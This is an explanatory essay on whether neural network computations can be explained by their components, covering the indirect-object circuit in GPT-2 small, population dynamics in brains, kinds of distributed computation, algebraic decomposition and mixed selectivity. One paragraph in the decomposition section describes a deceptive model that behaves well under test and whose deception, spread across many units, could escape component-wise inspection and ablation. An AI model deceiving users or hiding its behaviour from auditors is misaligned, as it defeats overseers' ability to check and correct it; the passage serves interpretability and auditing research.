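# Distributed population computation and the limits of explaining neural networks by their components

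## Parts, populations and the aim of reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the network performs well, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Researchers try to work it out afterwards, as an engineer might by taking apart an unfamiliar machine, so they call this reverse engineering. Their explanations usually identify parts of the network and describe what each contributes to a particular behaviour.

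Neuroscientists long explained brains the same way, cell by cell. Many now start instead from the joint activity of a whole population of cells. Whether artificial networks also need to be explained this way is an open question.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A sequence model takes in a series of items, such as words or sensor readings, and produces outputs that depend on their order. A recurrent network does this with a set of units, or neurons, each of which has one number at any moment, its activity. At every step each neuron sums the activities of the others, multiplied by connection weights, adds the current input and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function (one that cuts off negative values, for instance). For the network as a whole the rule is

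x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),

where x(t) is the list of all activities at step t, u(t) is the input and f contains the weights. The same f applies at every step. Whatever the network retains of earlier inputs must be in x, because nothing else passes from one step to the next. A further set of weights C turns the activities into an output, y(t) = Cx(t).

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has no such loop inside a single pass. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Successive layers add to this stream. Within each layer, several attention heads each compute an output from the stream x and add it back, giving x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds another term. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score,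 or logit, for every possible next token.

Only the attention heads move information between positions. Each head has two pairs of weight matrices. The first pair compares positions to produce an attention pattern, which is a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens. The second pair determines what the head copies from the tokens with high weight. An MLP block processes each position separately, using a layer of neurons much like those of a recurrent network. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

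Describing such a network requires choosing a set of axes. The activities of N neurons are the coordinates of a point in an N-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. An analyst can also rotate the axes, so that each new axis is a weighted sum of neurons. Either set of axes is a basis. A feature is a direction in this space, or a small subspace, that researchers take to represent one variable, such as the language of a text. It may line up with a single neuron, as early work on image models suggested for properties like redness. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* how this simple match failed once researchers found neurons that responded to unrelated things. Many now attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. They also point out that people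 use "feature" for both the property in the input and the direction inside the network, and that the two need separate names. A component is any part that has its own role in an explanation, whether a neuron, head, MLP block or feature.

### A circuit for one small task

The best-known explanation of this kind for a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 between the two logits. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

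Wang and colleagues used two kinds of intervention to find out which heads carry out these steps. The first, ablation, replaces a component's activity with something uninformative to show what depends on it. The crudest replacement is zero, but later layers may rely on a component's average output, in which case zeroing it does more damage than intended. Wang and colleagues instead used each head's average over sentences built on the same template with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information that identifies the answer. In activation patching, a more delicate method, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies a component's activity from one run into the other, and measures how far the output shifts. Wang and colleagues restricted the copying to direct routes between chosen components, a variant they named path patching, to separate a head's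 own effect from effects that pass through other heads.

Working backwards from the logits, they first found three "name mover" heads in the late layers, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. When they simulated one of these heads attending only to a given name, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The name movers copy "Mary" because four earlier heads steer their attention away from "John". Those four heads depend on others that detect the repetition of "John" and pass on mostly the position of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself. The full account has 26 heads in seven classes. A circuit is a subgraph of components like this one that is said to be causally responsible for a behaviour.

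With every head outside the circuit ablated, the logit gap stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. Faithfulness, the closeness of the circuit's output to the model's, was thus 87%. The account also yielded a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting duplicates, a second mention of Mary should confuse it, and adding one raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. (Wang and colleagues concede that one could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.)

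In the same experiments, however, ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit gap by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else, took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They then looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, which should not happen if the circuit includes everything the model uses. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies. A step-by-step search for the worst case found sets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, nearly the whole effect, and these sets usually cut across the seven classes and made no evident sense. The model also did well without any single MLP block except the first, yet failed when the researchers removed all the later ones together. Either redundancy or a job that the blocks do jointly could produce that result,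 and ablating one block at a time cannot distinguish between them.

GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards and the task is artificial, but the model is still a common test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because there is an existing circuit to compare against.

### The population as a moving point

Neuroscientists who study populations instead treat the firing rates of all recorded neurons at one moment as the coordinates of a single point, the population state, and follow that point's path through time, its trajectory. In *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) introduce the idea with a frictionless pendulum. The pendulum's position and velocity determine what it does next, so one can draw a plane with those two axes and an arrow at every point showing where the pendulum goes from there. An outside push moves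 the point off its path, and it then follows the arrows from its new position. A recurrent network's update rule defines a field of arrows in the same way, with one dimension for each neuron.

A field in a hundred dimensions can be described partly by its fixed points, although it cannot be drawn. A fixed point is a state x* that the rule leaves unchanged, so that f(x*, u) = x* while the input u stays constant. If nearby states move towards it, it is an attractor, and it can serve as a memory because small disturbances die away. A saddle point attracts states along some directions and repels them along others, so two states on either side of it end up far apart, which suits a decision between two options. Fixed points can also form a continuous line or ring, and the state can store a quantity such as a position by resting anywhere along it. *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of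 navigation and context inference* describes a pair of such rings in networks that received velocity signals and cues about context.

Researchers find these landmarks in a trained network by using a computer to search for states that barely change under f. The dynamics close to a fixed point are approximately linear, and a linear system can do little besides decay, grow and oscillate, so a person can understand the dynamics near each one. Vyas and colleagues warn that the approximation can fail far from the fixed points.

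There is some evidence that brains use attractors. In one area of mouse motor cortex, activity during the delay before a movement drifts towards fixed points that correspond to the possible movement directions. Vyas and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers disturbed this activity with light. The fixed points withstood the disturbance, but the activity occasionally jumped from one to the other, and the mouse then made the wrong movement.

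The population view can explain why preparing a reach does not move a monkey's arm, which a list of cell types cannot. Many neurons in the monkey's motor cortex fire both while the animal prepares a reach and while it carries the reach out. Researchers who sorted these neurons into classes found no bias during preparation towards inhibitory cells that might hold the movement back. Vyas and colleagues favour the explanation that the muscles respond to certain weighted sums of the activity, and that preparation mostly changes the activity in ways that leave those sums alone. Suppose that the summed rate of two neurons drives a muscle. If one neuron speeds up by five spikes a second while the other slows down by five, the muscle receives the same drive. A recording of either neuron alone would not show that the drive stayed the same. This explanation still has parts, which are the directions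 in state space that affect the muscles and the directions that do not.

Transformers fit the picture less well. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) treats depth as if it were time. The state is the residual stream at the last token, which passes through 64 half-layers in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. It reports attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. The behaviour is only attractor-like because a fixed point in the strict sense requires the same rule to be applied repeatedly, and each layer of a transformer has its own weights.

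### From single cells to populations

For most of the twentieth century neuroscientists followed the neuron doctrine, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuron doctrine* (2017) defines as the idea that neurons are the fundamental units of the nervous system and that to understand their activity is to understand the brain. Experimenters looked for each cell's receptive field, the feature of the outside world that makes it fire, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found a regular arrangement of such cells in the early visual cortex. Cells in motor and association areas were harder to describe this way. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, recall that the activity of motor neurons correlated with the path and speed of a movement but also with muscle force, and that the correlations changed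 over time. According to a short history in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Apostolos Georgopoulos and others turned in the 1980s to the information that many cells carry jointly, and by 2013 researchers were also studying how that joint activity evolves. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, credit the shift to electrodes that record hundreds or thousands of cells at once and to the discovery of mixed selectivity, the response of one neuron to a combination of several variables. They do not think that studying populations has made single neurons obsolete, since in many sensory systems a cell's tuning is still among the most direct descriptions of the code.

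### Decomposition and localization

The philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson named two strategies scientists use to study complex systems. Decomposition divides what the system does into simpler operations, and localization assigns each operation to a part of the system. The indirect-object work uses both. It divides the task into finding, discarding and outputting names, then assigns these steps to classes of heads.

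One strategy can succeed where the other fails. In the reaching example, holding back a movement and driving it are distinct operations, but no separate groups of cells perform them. Conversely, researchers sometimes know that a part matters but not what it does. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region stopped the birds from singing, which suggested that the song depends on that region. But birds with permanent damage to the same region soon sang again. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream, so its effect on singing was weaker evidence about the region's own function than it first seemed.

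Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and whole animals without assuming that one of these levels is the true one. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. This view makes it harder to show that a computation has no parts, because if neurons fail as components, attention heads or features may work, and if those fail, researchers can try other bases.

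The claim that some computations in a sequence model do not divide into components with separate roles has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the parts exist, but in a basis other than neurons or heads. The strong version is that no choice of parts gives stable, separate roles that are simpler to describe than the whole.

The answer matters for checking a model from the inside. An auditor might want to know whether a model deceives its users, which Williams and colleagues count among the field's open problems. Good behaviour under test would not settle this, since a capable deceiver would also behave well. If the deception ran through a few heads or a single feature, the auditor could monitor that component, ablate it and see whether the deception stopped. If it existed only in the joint activity of many units, the auditor could examine every component individually and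 find nothing wrong. Ablation might also mislead, because other components can take over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. To learn much from the inspection, the auditor would first have to know which combinations of units to measure.

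## What it means for a computation to be distributed

A computation in a neural network can be distributed in at least five senses: it may be spread, superposed, redundant, diffuse or collective. Only a collective computation casts doubt on whether the network has parts. Each sense needs its own test, because ablating neurons one at a time may barely change the network's behavior in any of the five cases and so does little to distinguish them.

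### Five senses of the word

A spread computation involves many neurons but becomes simple in another basis. Connectionists, who model thought with networks of simple units, were arguing about this in the 1980s. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues held that human thought is better described in terms of units and their activations, and they set out to explain older notions, such as the schema, in those terms. Smolensky also wrote a chapter on the neural and conceptual interpretation of these models for the second volume of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, Smolensky (1987) described one network at two levels. Each unit has only a fine-grained meaning and plays a small part in representing many things, while concepts correspond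 to patterns of activity over many units. He expected descriptions in terms of patterns to be approximate in many cases.

A linear network can be described exactly by the strengths of patterns of activity across its neurons. If the neurons' activity x updates by x′ = Wx, and the columns of an invertible matrix Q are the patterns, then the pattern strengths z follow a rule of the same form, z′ = (Q⁻¹WQ)z. To test whether a computation is distributed, an experimenter looks for a few patterns that account for the behaviour and removes the activity along them from all neurons at once. If the computation is distributed, the behaviour should then fail, whereas removing the same number of random patterns should have little effect.

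Superposition also uses many neurons per feature, but no change of basis can give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a readout along its direction gives 1 and the other two readouts give −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. When two features are active at that strength, the readout for each of them is only 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel and every readout is zero. The test for superposition is therefore to activate more features together and see whether the readouts get worse. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) leaves open whether the search for features should cover some of the neurons in a layer or all of them.

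In a redundant computation, several components can each perform the whole computation. The backup heads in GPT-2 small come close to this, since they took over when experimenters ablated the name mover heads. Researchers can test for redundancy by keeping one component and removing its substitutes, because a redundant computation still works after that removal.

In a diffuse computation, each component contributes a small part of the result, and no single component can produce it alone. Suppose a thousand neurons each add 0.001 to a logit. Removing any hundred of them lowers the logit by 0.1, and keeping only one leaves a contribution of 0.001. The damage from removing a group equals the sum of the damage from removing each member separately. For redundant components, that sum is close to zero, even though removing the whole group destroys the computation. The same comparison could be made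 for the later MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, where the model still worked without any one block but not without all of them.

A computation is collective in the strict sense if what happens next depends on how the values of its supposed parts fit together, in every basis the analyst is willing to use. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies one part's value from the first run into the second. If the part has a role of its own, the outcome follows from that role. If the computation is collective, the copied value has no meaning apart from the values it came with, and the network ends up in a state that belongs to neither run.

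### The weak and strong claims stated exactly

To describe a network by parts, an analyst picks an invertible change of coordinates z = T(x), sorts the new coordinates into groups and writes a rule for each group. The rule calculates the group's next value from its present value, the input and the values of any other groups the analyst includes in the rule. If T only reorders the neurons, each group is a set of neurons.

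A successful description has to meet three conditions:

- It is stable: the same groups and rules hold for all the inputs and time steps under study.
- Its parts are separate: an experimenter who changes one part affects the others only through the connections that the description lists.
- It is simpler than the whole: the rules and connections take less space to write down than the network's own update rule on the states it actually visits.

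The weak claim is that some allowed T gives such a description, but no allowed T whose parts are neurons or heads does. The strong claim is that no allowed T gives one.

Both claims depend on which changes T are allowed. If T can only reorder neurons, the strong claim will often be true but not very interesting. If T can be any invertible function, the strong claim is very hard to defend. The analyst has to fix the class of allowed changes before looking for parts, because otherwise they could widen it after finding none or narrow it to exclude parts they dislike.

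A part can also have more than one dimension. A part that cannot be divided further establishes the strong claim only if it is so large that describing it is no simpler than describing the whole computation.

### A counter that rotates

The smallest useful example has two units, with activities x and y, and counts input pulses modulo 12, as a clock counts hours. Count n is the point at angle 30n degrees on a circle of radius 1, so x = cos(30n°) and y = sin(30n°). Every pulse turns the point by 30 degrees:

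x′ = 0.87x − 0.50y
y′ = 0.50x + 0.87y

After twelve pulses the point is back where it began.

The value of x alone does not identify the count or determine the next value of x. At count 2, x is cos 60°, or 0.5. At count 10, it is cos 300°, which is also 0.5. One pulse later, x is 0 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. The other unit has the same ambiguity at counts 2 and 4.

Other axes do not help. A one-dimensional part would need a line through the centre that the update maps onto itself, but turning the plane by 30 degrees turns every line in it by 30 degrees. In algebraic terms, a direction v would have to satisfy Rv = λv, where R is the rotation, and this requires λ² − 1.73λ + 1 = 0. The discriminant is 3 − 4 = −1, so no real λ exists. The plane is the smallest part that any real linear change of basis can produce. (An axis tilted by 7.5 degrees does give the twelve counts twelve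 different values. Its next value then follows from its present one, but only by way of a twelve-entry table, which is no simpler than listing the counts.)

The exchange test is evidence against treating x and y as simply two parts that influence each other, like the parts of most machines. Putting x = 1 from a run at count 0 into a run at count 3, where x = 0 and y = 1, gives the point (1, 1), which is off the circle and halfway between the directions for counts 1 and 2. The choice of axes is also arbitrary, because any other pair at right angles gives exactly the same two equations.

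Complex numbers do split the plane. Let z = x + iy and w = x − iy. Then z′ = (0.87 + 0.50i)z and w′ = (0.87 − 0.50i)w, so each changes independently of the other. This split is of little use to an experimenter because each complex number contains two real ones, w is only the complex conjugate of z, and setting w to zero while keeping z would require neurons with complex-valued activities.

Polar coordinates give a more useful split, though the change of coordinates is nonlinear. The angle holds the count and advances by 30 degrees per pulse, while the radius holds the strength of the signal and stays constant. The same counter therefore has one part if the analyst allows only real linear changes of basis, two if the analyst allows complex ones, and a different two if the analyst allows polar coordinates. Whether brains and trained networks compute by rotation, and whether language models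 have features that need more than one dimension, are empirical questions.

### The same counter on a thousand units

Now spread the plane over 1,000 units. Give unit i a preferred angle φᵢ, with the angles at equal intervals round the circle, and let its activity be

aᵢ = x cos φᵢ + y sin φᵢ.

Two weighted sums recover the original point: x = (2/1000) Σ aᵢ cos φᵢ and y = (2/1000) Σ aᵢ sin φᵢ. These sums are collective variables, which are quantities that are defined over many units and follow their own update rule. Here, each update still rotates the point (x, y) by 30 degrees.

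Silencing one unit removes one term from each sum. The decoded point moves by (2/1000)|aᵢ|, which averages 0.0013 and never exceeds 0.002. Neighbouring counts are 0.52 apart, so this error is too small to change the count. An experimenter who silenced the thousand units one at a time would find that the network still counts correctly each time. But removing the activity along two patterns, the cosines and the sines, stops the counter at once.

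The effect is this small only for a single reading. If the unit stays silent while the network's own connections carry the count forward, each pulse shrinks the circle by about a thousandth on average. After a thousand pulses, the radius has fallen to 37% of its original value, although the angle has hardly drifted. A network that had to count for long would need some way to restore the radius.

This counter is distributed in three senses. It is spread, because two patterns describe what a thousand neurons do. Its readout is diffuse, because it is the sum of many small terms. The plane is collective, because neither of its dimensions has a role without the other. The counter is not redundant, because the two sums fail when only one unit remains.

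The counter satisfies the weak claim but is a counterexample to the strong one. "A plane that turns by 30 degrees per pulse" is a far shorter description than a table of a million connection weights. Williams and colleagues describe nested mechanisms, in which an activity treated as simple at one level has a further explanation at the level below. The plane fits this description because it is a part of the network, and how it works can be explained in terms of the thousand units.

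### Why the neurons' own axes still matter

So far the update has been linear, and a linear network has no preferred axes. The strong claim also rarely holds for linear networks. Unless some of the rates at which its patterns grow, decay or rotate happen to coincide, a linear network's state splits into lines and planes that never influence one another. A large block that cannot be divided would have to come from a nonlinearity.

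Most networks apply their nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron basis special. Consider two neurons that set negative values to 0, and describe their state by its sum and difference. The state (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), so its sum changes from 0 to 1. The state (0, 0) also has a sum of 0, but it stays the same. The new sum therefore depends on the difference as well as the old sum. The function mixes coordinates like this in almost any basis other than the neuron basis. If x is the state in the neuron basis and z is the same state in new coordinates, with x = Qz, then f(x) becomes Q⁻¹f(Qz) in the new coordinates. This acts on each coordinate separately only if Q does no more than reorder, stretch or flip the axes.

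Transformers contain both situations. The neurons inside an MLP block each pass through a nonlinear function, so their axes are special. The axes of the residual stream are not special because, normalization steps aside, an analyst could rotate them and adjust the weight matrices of the heads and MLP blocks to match without changing the model's behaviour.

However, a special basis does not automatically supply the right components. If each of the thousand units in the counter cuts off its negative activity, about half of them are silent at any count. Because the preferred angles are evenly spaced, the two weighted sums still give a point at the correct angle, but at half the former radius. Doubling the connection weights restores the radius, and the plane turns as before. A large population can therefore average out a nonlinearity that acts on every unit. The same cut-off would ruin the two-unit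 version, because count 6 lies at (−1, 0) and would collapse to (0, 0).

### Loosely coupled parts and sums of parts

Few real systems split as cleanly as a linear network, and Herbert Simon proposed a looser standard in the 1960s. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The temperature evens out quickly among the cubicles of one room and slowly between rooms. Over a few minutes, each room behaves almost as though the others did not exist. Over hours, the rooms affect one another, but only their average temperatures matter, not the temperatures of individual cubicles.

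Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, which an analyst can measure by comparing coupling within the proposed parts with coupling between them. A defender of the strong claim would have to show that coupling between parts stays strong in every allowed basis. Even then, the parts could still have clear roles, because Simon's standard concerns only how strongly they interact.

The philosopher William Wimsatt asked when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. He called a property of a system aggregative if it stays the same when similar parts are swapped, changes only in amount when parts are added or removed, stays the same when the system is taken apart and its pieces are regrouped, and does not depend on the parts helping or hindering one another. Mass meets all four conditions for nearly all purposes. Most interesting properties fail at least one, and Wimsatt called those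 emergent even when the parts and their arrangement explained them completely.

His conditions are a good guide to diffuse computation, where the parts' contributions add up. They are much less useful for judging the strong claim, because a system can fail them and still have parts with clear roles. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small fails them because its heads have to act in a certain order, yet researchers could state the role of each class of heads. Evidence that a system's parts interact, or that the whole exceeds their sum, is therefore not evidence that those parts lack clear roles.

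### A theorem that always finds parts

A result from algebra seems to refute the strong claim. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in the 1960s that a cascade of simple parts can reproduce any finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. A network running on a digital computer is such a machine because it stores its activities to limited precision.

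The cascade needs only two kinds of part. A reset part either keeps its value or overwrites it. A group part shuffles its states reversibly, as a counter does. Each part responds only to the input and to the parts above it in the cascade.

The theorem splits the modulo-12 counter into three smaller parts, even though as a rotation it has no smaller real linear part. One part counts modulo 3. The other two are bits that together count modulo 4. The first bit flips at every pulse, and the second flips at each pulse that arrives while the first holds a 1. The remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 identify the count. For example, 7 is the only count below 12 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4.

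The groups of counts that leave the same remainder when divided by 3 are hard to find in the units. Each group, such as 1, 4, 7 and 10, forms a square around the centre of the circle. All three squares have the same centre, so any weighted sum of the units has the same average over each square, and no threshold on that sum can pick one square out. A linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activity, would therefore miss all three. A more flexible probe would succeed, but Davies and Khakzar report the worry that such probes can memorize the answers regardless of what the network represents.

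Intervening on the network does not settle which description is right either. An experimenter can turn the state by 120 degrees, which is four counts. This changes the remainder on division by 3 but not the remainder on division by 4, and the network counts on correctly from the new position. The algebraic parts therefore pass a causal test, even though nobody would say that the network was built from them. The rotating plane is preferable mainly because it is simpler to describe in terms of the units, whereas finding the remainders requires a table. The theorem does not guarantee such simplicity. The cascade may have many more states than the machine it reproduces, and its parts may correspond to groupings of whole-network states that no set of units encodes.

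### The algebra of two brain circuits

*Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs* (Dehghani, 2026) shows how large the gap can be by applying Krohn and Rhodes's algebra to small models of two circuits that recur across the brain. In divisive normalization, a neuron's response is divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours, which keeps responses in range. In winner-take-all competition, two populations each excite themselves and share an inhibitory pool, so one suppresses the other.

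The competition model has eight states because each of its two populations can be on or off, and so can the inhibition. If any one of its four inputs is held constant, the model settles into a fixed state, but switching between inputs can make it cycle. Suppose population 1 has won and the inhibition is on. A balanced input shuts both populations down, and an input favoring population 1 then brings it back with the inhibition off. Applying the same two inputs again leaves population 1 active and turns the inhibition back on. Repeating the pair toggles the inhibition indefinitely, with population 1 active after each repetition. Dehghani computed all 326 transformations of the eight states that sequences of inputs can produce, and 49 of them contain a cycle like this one.

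The study then combined the competition model with a four-state model of normalization, which gives 32 joint states. For each way of combining them, Dehghani looked for sets of states that some input sequence shuffles reversibly. With the two circuits unconnected, there were 34 such sets, and in none of them did both circuits change together. When the winner of the competition set the level of normalization, there were 57, and in 35 of them both circuits changed. The simplest cycle when the circuits are connected switches the inhibition and the normalization level together, so it belongs to neither circuit alone.

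Dehghani tried all 65,536 ways in which the competition could set the normalization, and 65,278 of them produced a joint cycle, so the result does not depend on one choice of connection. It depends more on timing. When each circuit drove the other and both updated simultaneously, a three-state cycle spanned the two, but with the study's standard connections it vanished as soon as one circuit updated before the other. Dehghani presents the models as algebraic probes, not as replicas of cortex, and warns that the results depend on how one divides continuous activity into discrete states.

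In this case, the description by parts is far longer than the description of the whole. The unconnected pair needs 24 components. The pair in which the winner sets the normalization has the same 32 states but needs 92 components, five of which are reversible swaps. The full cascade would allow 5.78 × 10²¹ combinations of component states. Dehghani could not build it, because a single element used up 14 gigabytes of memory, and so relies on the theorem to show that it exists. By contrast, a table of the original machine, with 32 states and four inputs, has only 128 entries.

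This machine is not a case of the strong claim, because it has a much shorter decomposition than the one the method yields, which is valid but not guaranteed to be the shortest. The machine consists of a competition rule, a normalization rule and a one-way connection between them. Each rule is stable, an experimenter could alter either one separately, and together they can be written in a few lines. Neither part has the joint cycle on its own, but the two parts and their connection explain it completely.

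## Neurons that respond to mixtures of variables

Dehghani built those models from two known circuits, so their parts were known from the start, but a brain recording doesn't identify the parts. Outside the primary sensory areas, a typical cortical neuron responds to some combination of what the animal sees, what it remembers and what it is about to do. Researchers often cite this mixed selectivity as a reason to study populations instead of single cells. How much we can infer from it about the parts depends on the kind of mixing and on how the rest of the brain uses the neurons' responses.

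### Pure, linear and nonlinear mixtures

Suppose two variables, a and b, such as the shape and colour of a picture, each take the value 0 or 1. A neuron has pure selectivity if its firing rate depends on only one of them, as in 5 + 10a spikes per second. It has linear mixed selectivity if the rate is a sum of separate effects, such as 5 + 10a + 4b. If no such sum fits, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. For example, a neuron that fires at 5 + 10ab speeds up only when both variables are 1, so a has an effect only when b is 1.

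Four average firing rates, one for each combination of a and b, are enough to detect the difference. The sum of the rates for (1,1) and (0,0), minus the sum of the rates for (1,0) and (0,1), is zero if the separate effects of a and b add, and 10 for the neuron that fires at 5 + 10ab.

Not all researchers separate pure from mixed selectivity in the same way. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, count additive mixing as pure. Whether a neuron counts as pure or mixed also depends on the experimenter's list of variables. A neuron that fires when a and b differ responds to a nonlinear mixture of a and b, but it is purely selective if "different" is listed as a variable. Vaccari and colleagues warn that "variable" is a vague term for this reason, and that some mixed cells may appear pure because the experiment varied too little.

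### Fourteen classifications out of sixteen

Two binary variables make four conditions. A yes-or-no classification assigns an answer to each condition, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible classifications. A linear readout, a simple model of a downstream neuron, multiplies each incoming rate by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. If its inputs are two pure neurons with rates a and b, the four conditions are the corners of a square, and the readout can only separate them with a straight line, outputting yes on one side.

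Fourteen of the sixteen classifications are possible this way. Two give the same answer everywhere, four depend on a single variable, and eight single out one corner. The other two are exclusive-or, which is yes when exactly one variable is 1, and its negation. Both group diagonally opposite corners together. With weights w and v and threshold θ, exclusive-or requires w > θ and v > θ. It also requires θ ≥ 0 and w + v ≤ θ, because (0,0) and (1,1) must both get a no. But the first two conditions give w + v > 2θ, and 2θ is at least θ because θ ≥ 0, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions.

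Another linear neuron is no help. Putting weight u on a neuron with rate a + b has the same effect as adding u to both w and v. A neuron that fires only for the conjunction, at rate ab, lifts the corner (1,1) out of the plane of the square. The sum a + b − 2ab is then 1 for the two exclusive-or conditions and 0 for the others, so a threshold of 0.5 solves the problem. In fact all 16 classifications become possible. If y₀₀, y₁₀, y₀₁ and y₁₁ are the desired answers, the sum

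y₀₀ + (y₁₀ − y₀₀)a + (y₀₁ − y₀₀)b + (y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀)ab

reproduces them exactly.

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) describe a trade-off between this flexibility in separating conditions and the ability to generalize across them. A readout of the two pure neurons that is trained to detect a while b is 0 will still work when b is 1. If the population instead has one neuron for each of the four conditions, the neurons that fire when b is 1 were silent during training, so training did not teach the readout how to weight them.

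### Monkeys remembering two objects

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) looked for this advantage in 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two objects in sequence, with a delay after each, and then had to show that it remembered both objects and their order. In recognition blocks it watched another sequence and released a bar if the sequence matched. In recall blocks it saw three objects together and looked at the two earlier ones in the right order. The four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two versions of the task gave 24 conditions.

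Many of the neurons mixed these variables nonlinearly. One responded when object C came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only after C.

The researchers then removed every neuron's selectivity for one variable and tested whether the population still carried information about that variable. To remove selectivity for the task version, for example, they added noise that made each neuron's average response over the 12 recognition conditions equal to its average over the 12 recall conditions, but preserved the differences between individual conditions. Information about the version can survive in the interactions between variables. Suppose there are only two objects, and a neuron fires for A in recall blocks and for B in recognition blocks. Its average rate is the same in both versions,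 but anyone who knows which object the monkey saw can work out the version from the neuron's firing rate.

Before this manipulation, decoders reached nearly 100% accuracy at their best for all three variables. Afterwards they could still decode all three. Accuracy for the task version started at chance and climbed as the monkey had more to remember, which makes sense arithmetically. Before the first object appears there are only two conditions, and equal averages leave nothing to decode. With 12 conditions on each side, a weighted sum can have equal averages and still put almost every condition on the correct side of a threshold, provided that a few exceptions are large. (Many of the neurons came from different recording sessions, and the researchers combined them into one artificial population. They report that the correlations lost this way made little difference.)

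Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality, the number of axes needed to locate all the activity patterns, by counting classifications. Counting axes directly is unreliable because noise scatters points in every direction. There are 2²⁴ ways to classify 24 conditions into two groups. The researchers estimated how many of these a linear readout could learn and still get right on trials outside its training set, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. The estimate rose to the maximum of 24 as they enlarged the population, in part with artificial neurons made by swapping the object labels of real ones. For simulated pure neurons with matching noise, it stayed below 8.

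They also compared correct trials with errors on the recall task, using the 121 neurons with enough errors to analyse. Dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on errors. Differences in trial numbers, firing rates or variability did not account for the drop. The monkeys had apparently not forgotten the objects, because a decoder could identify both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones. The drop remained when the researchers subtracted the additive part of each neuron's response, but disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

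This is good evidence that nonlinear mixing accompanies correct performance, but weaker evidence that it causes correct performance. Rigotti and colleagues point out that strongly nonlinear neurons are also more sensitive to influences unrelated to the task. Distraction might therefore separately increase a monkey's errors and lower the dimensionality of its neural activity. Testing for causation would require disrupting the nonlinear component in a working brain, but Rigotti and colleagues subtracted it from recordings of completed trials.

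### Mixing as protection against noise

Mixing could be useful even to an animal that needs few classifications. Johnston and colleagues asked how often noise would make a decoder mistake one stimulus for another. Their stimuli have K features with n possible values each, and each neuron in a code of order O responds to one combination of O feature values. Order 1 is pure selectivity. If C(K, O) is the number of ways to choose O features from K, then

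- the population needs C(K, O) × nᴼ neurons,
- each stimulus costs an energy, or sum of squared firing rates, of C(K, O),
- the squared distance between the two most similar patterns is 2C(K − 1, O − 1).

The smallest noise that can cause an error is half the distance between those two patterns. The squared distance divided by the energy is 2O/K, so higher orders separate stimuli better for the same energy.

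With two shapes and two colours, a pure code has one neuron for each shape and each colour, and two of the four fire for any stimulus. A red square and a blue square differ in two neurons, so the squared distance between their responses is 2, and each response uses an energy of 2. An order-2 code also has four neurons, one per combination, but only one fires at a time. The squared distance is still 2, but the energy is only 1. If the active neuron fires harder, so that it uses the same energy as the pure code, the squared distance doubles to 4. Higher-order codes usually need more neurons, however. For six features with ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons, an order-2 code 1,500 and an order-6 code a million.

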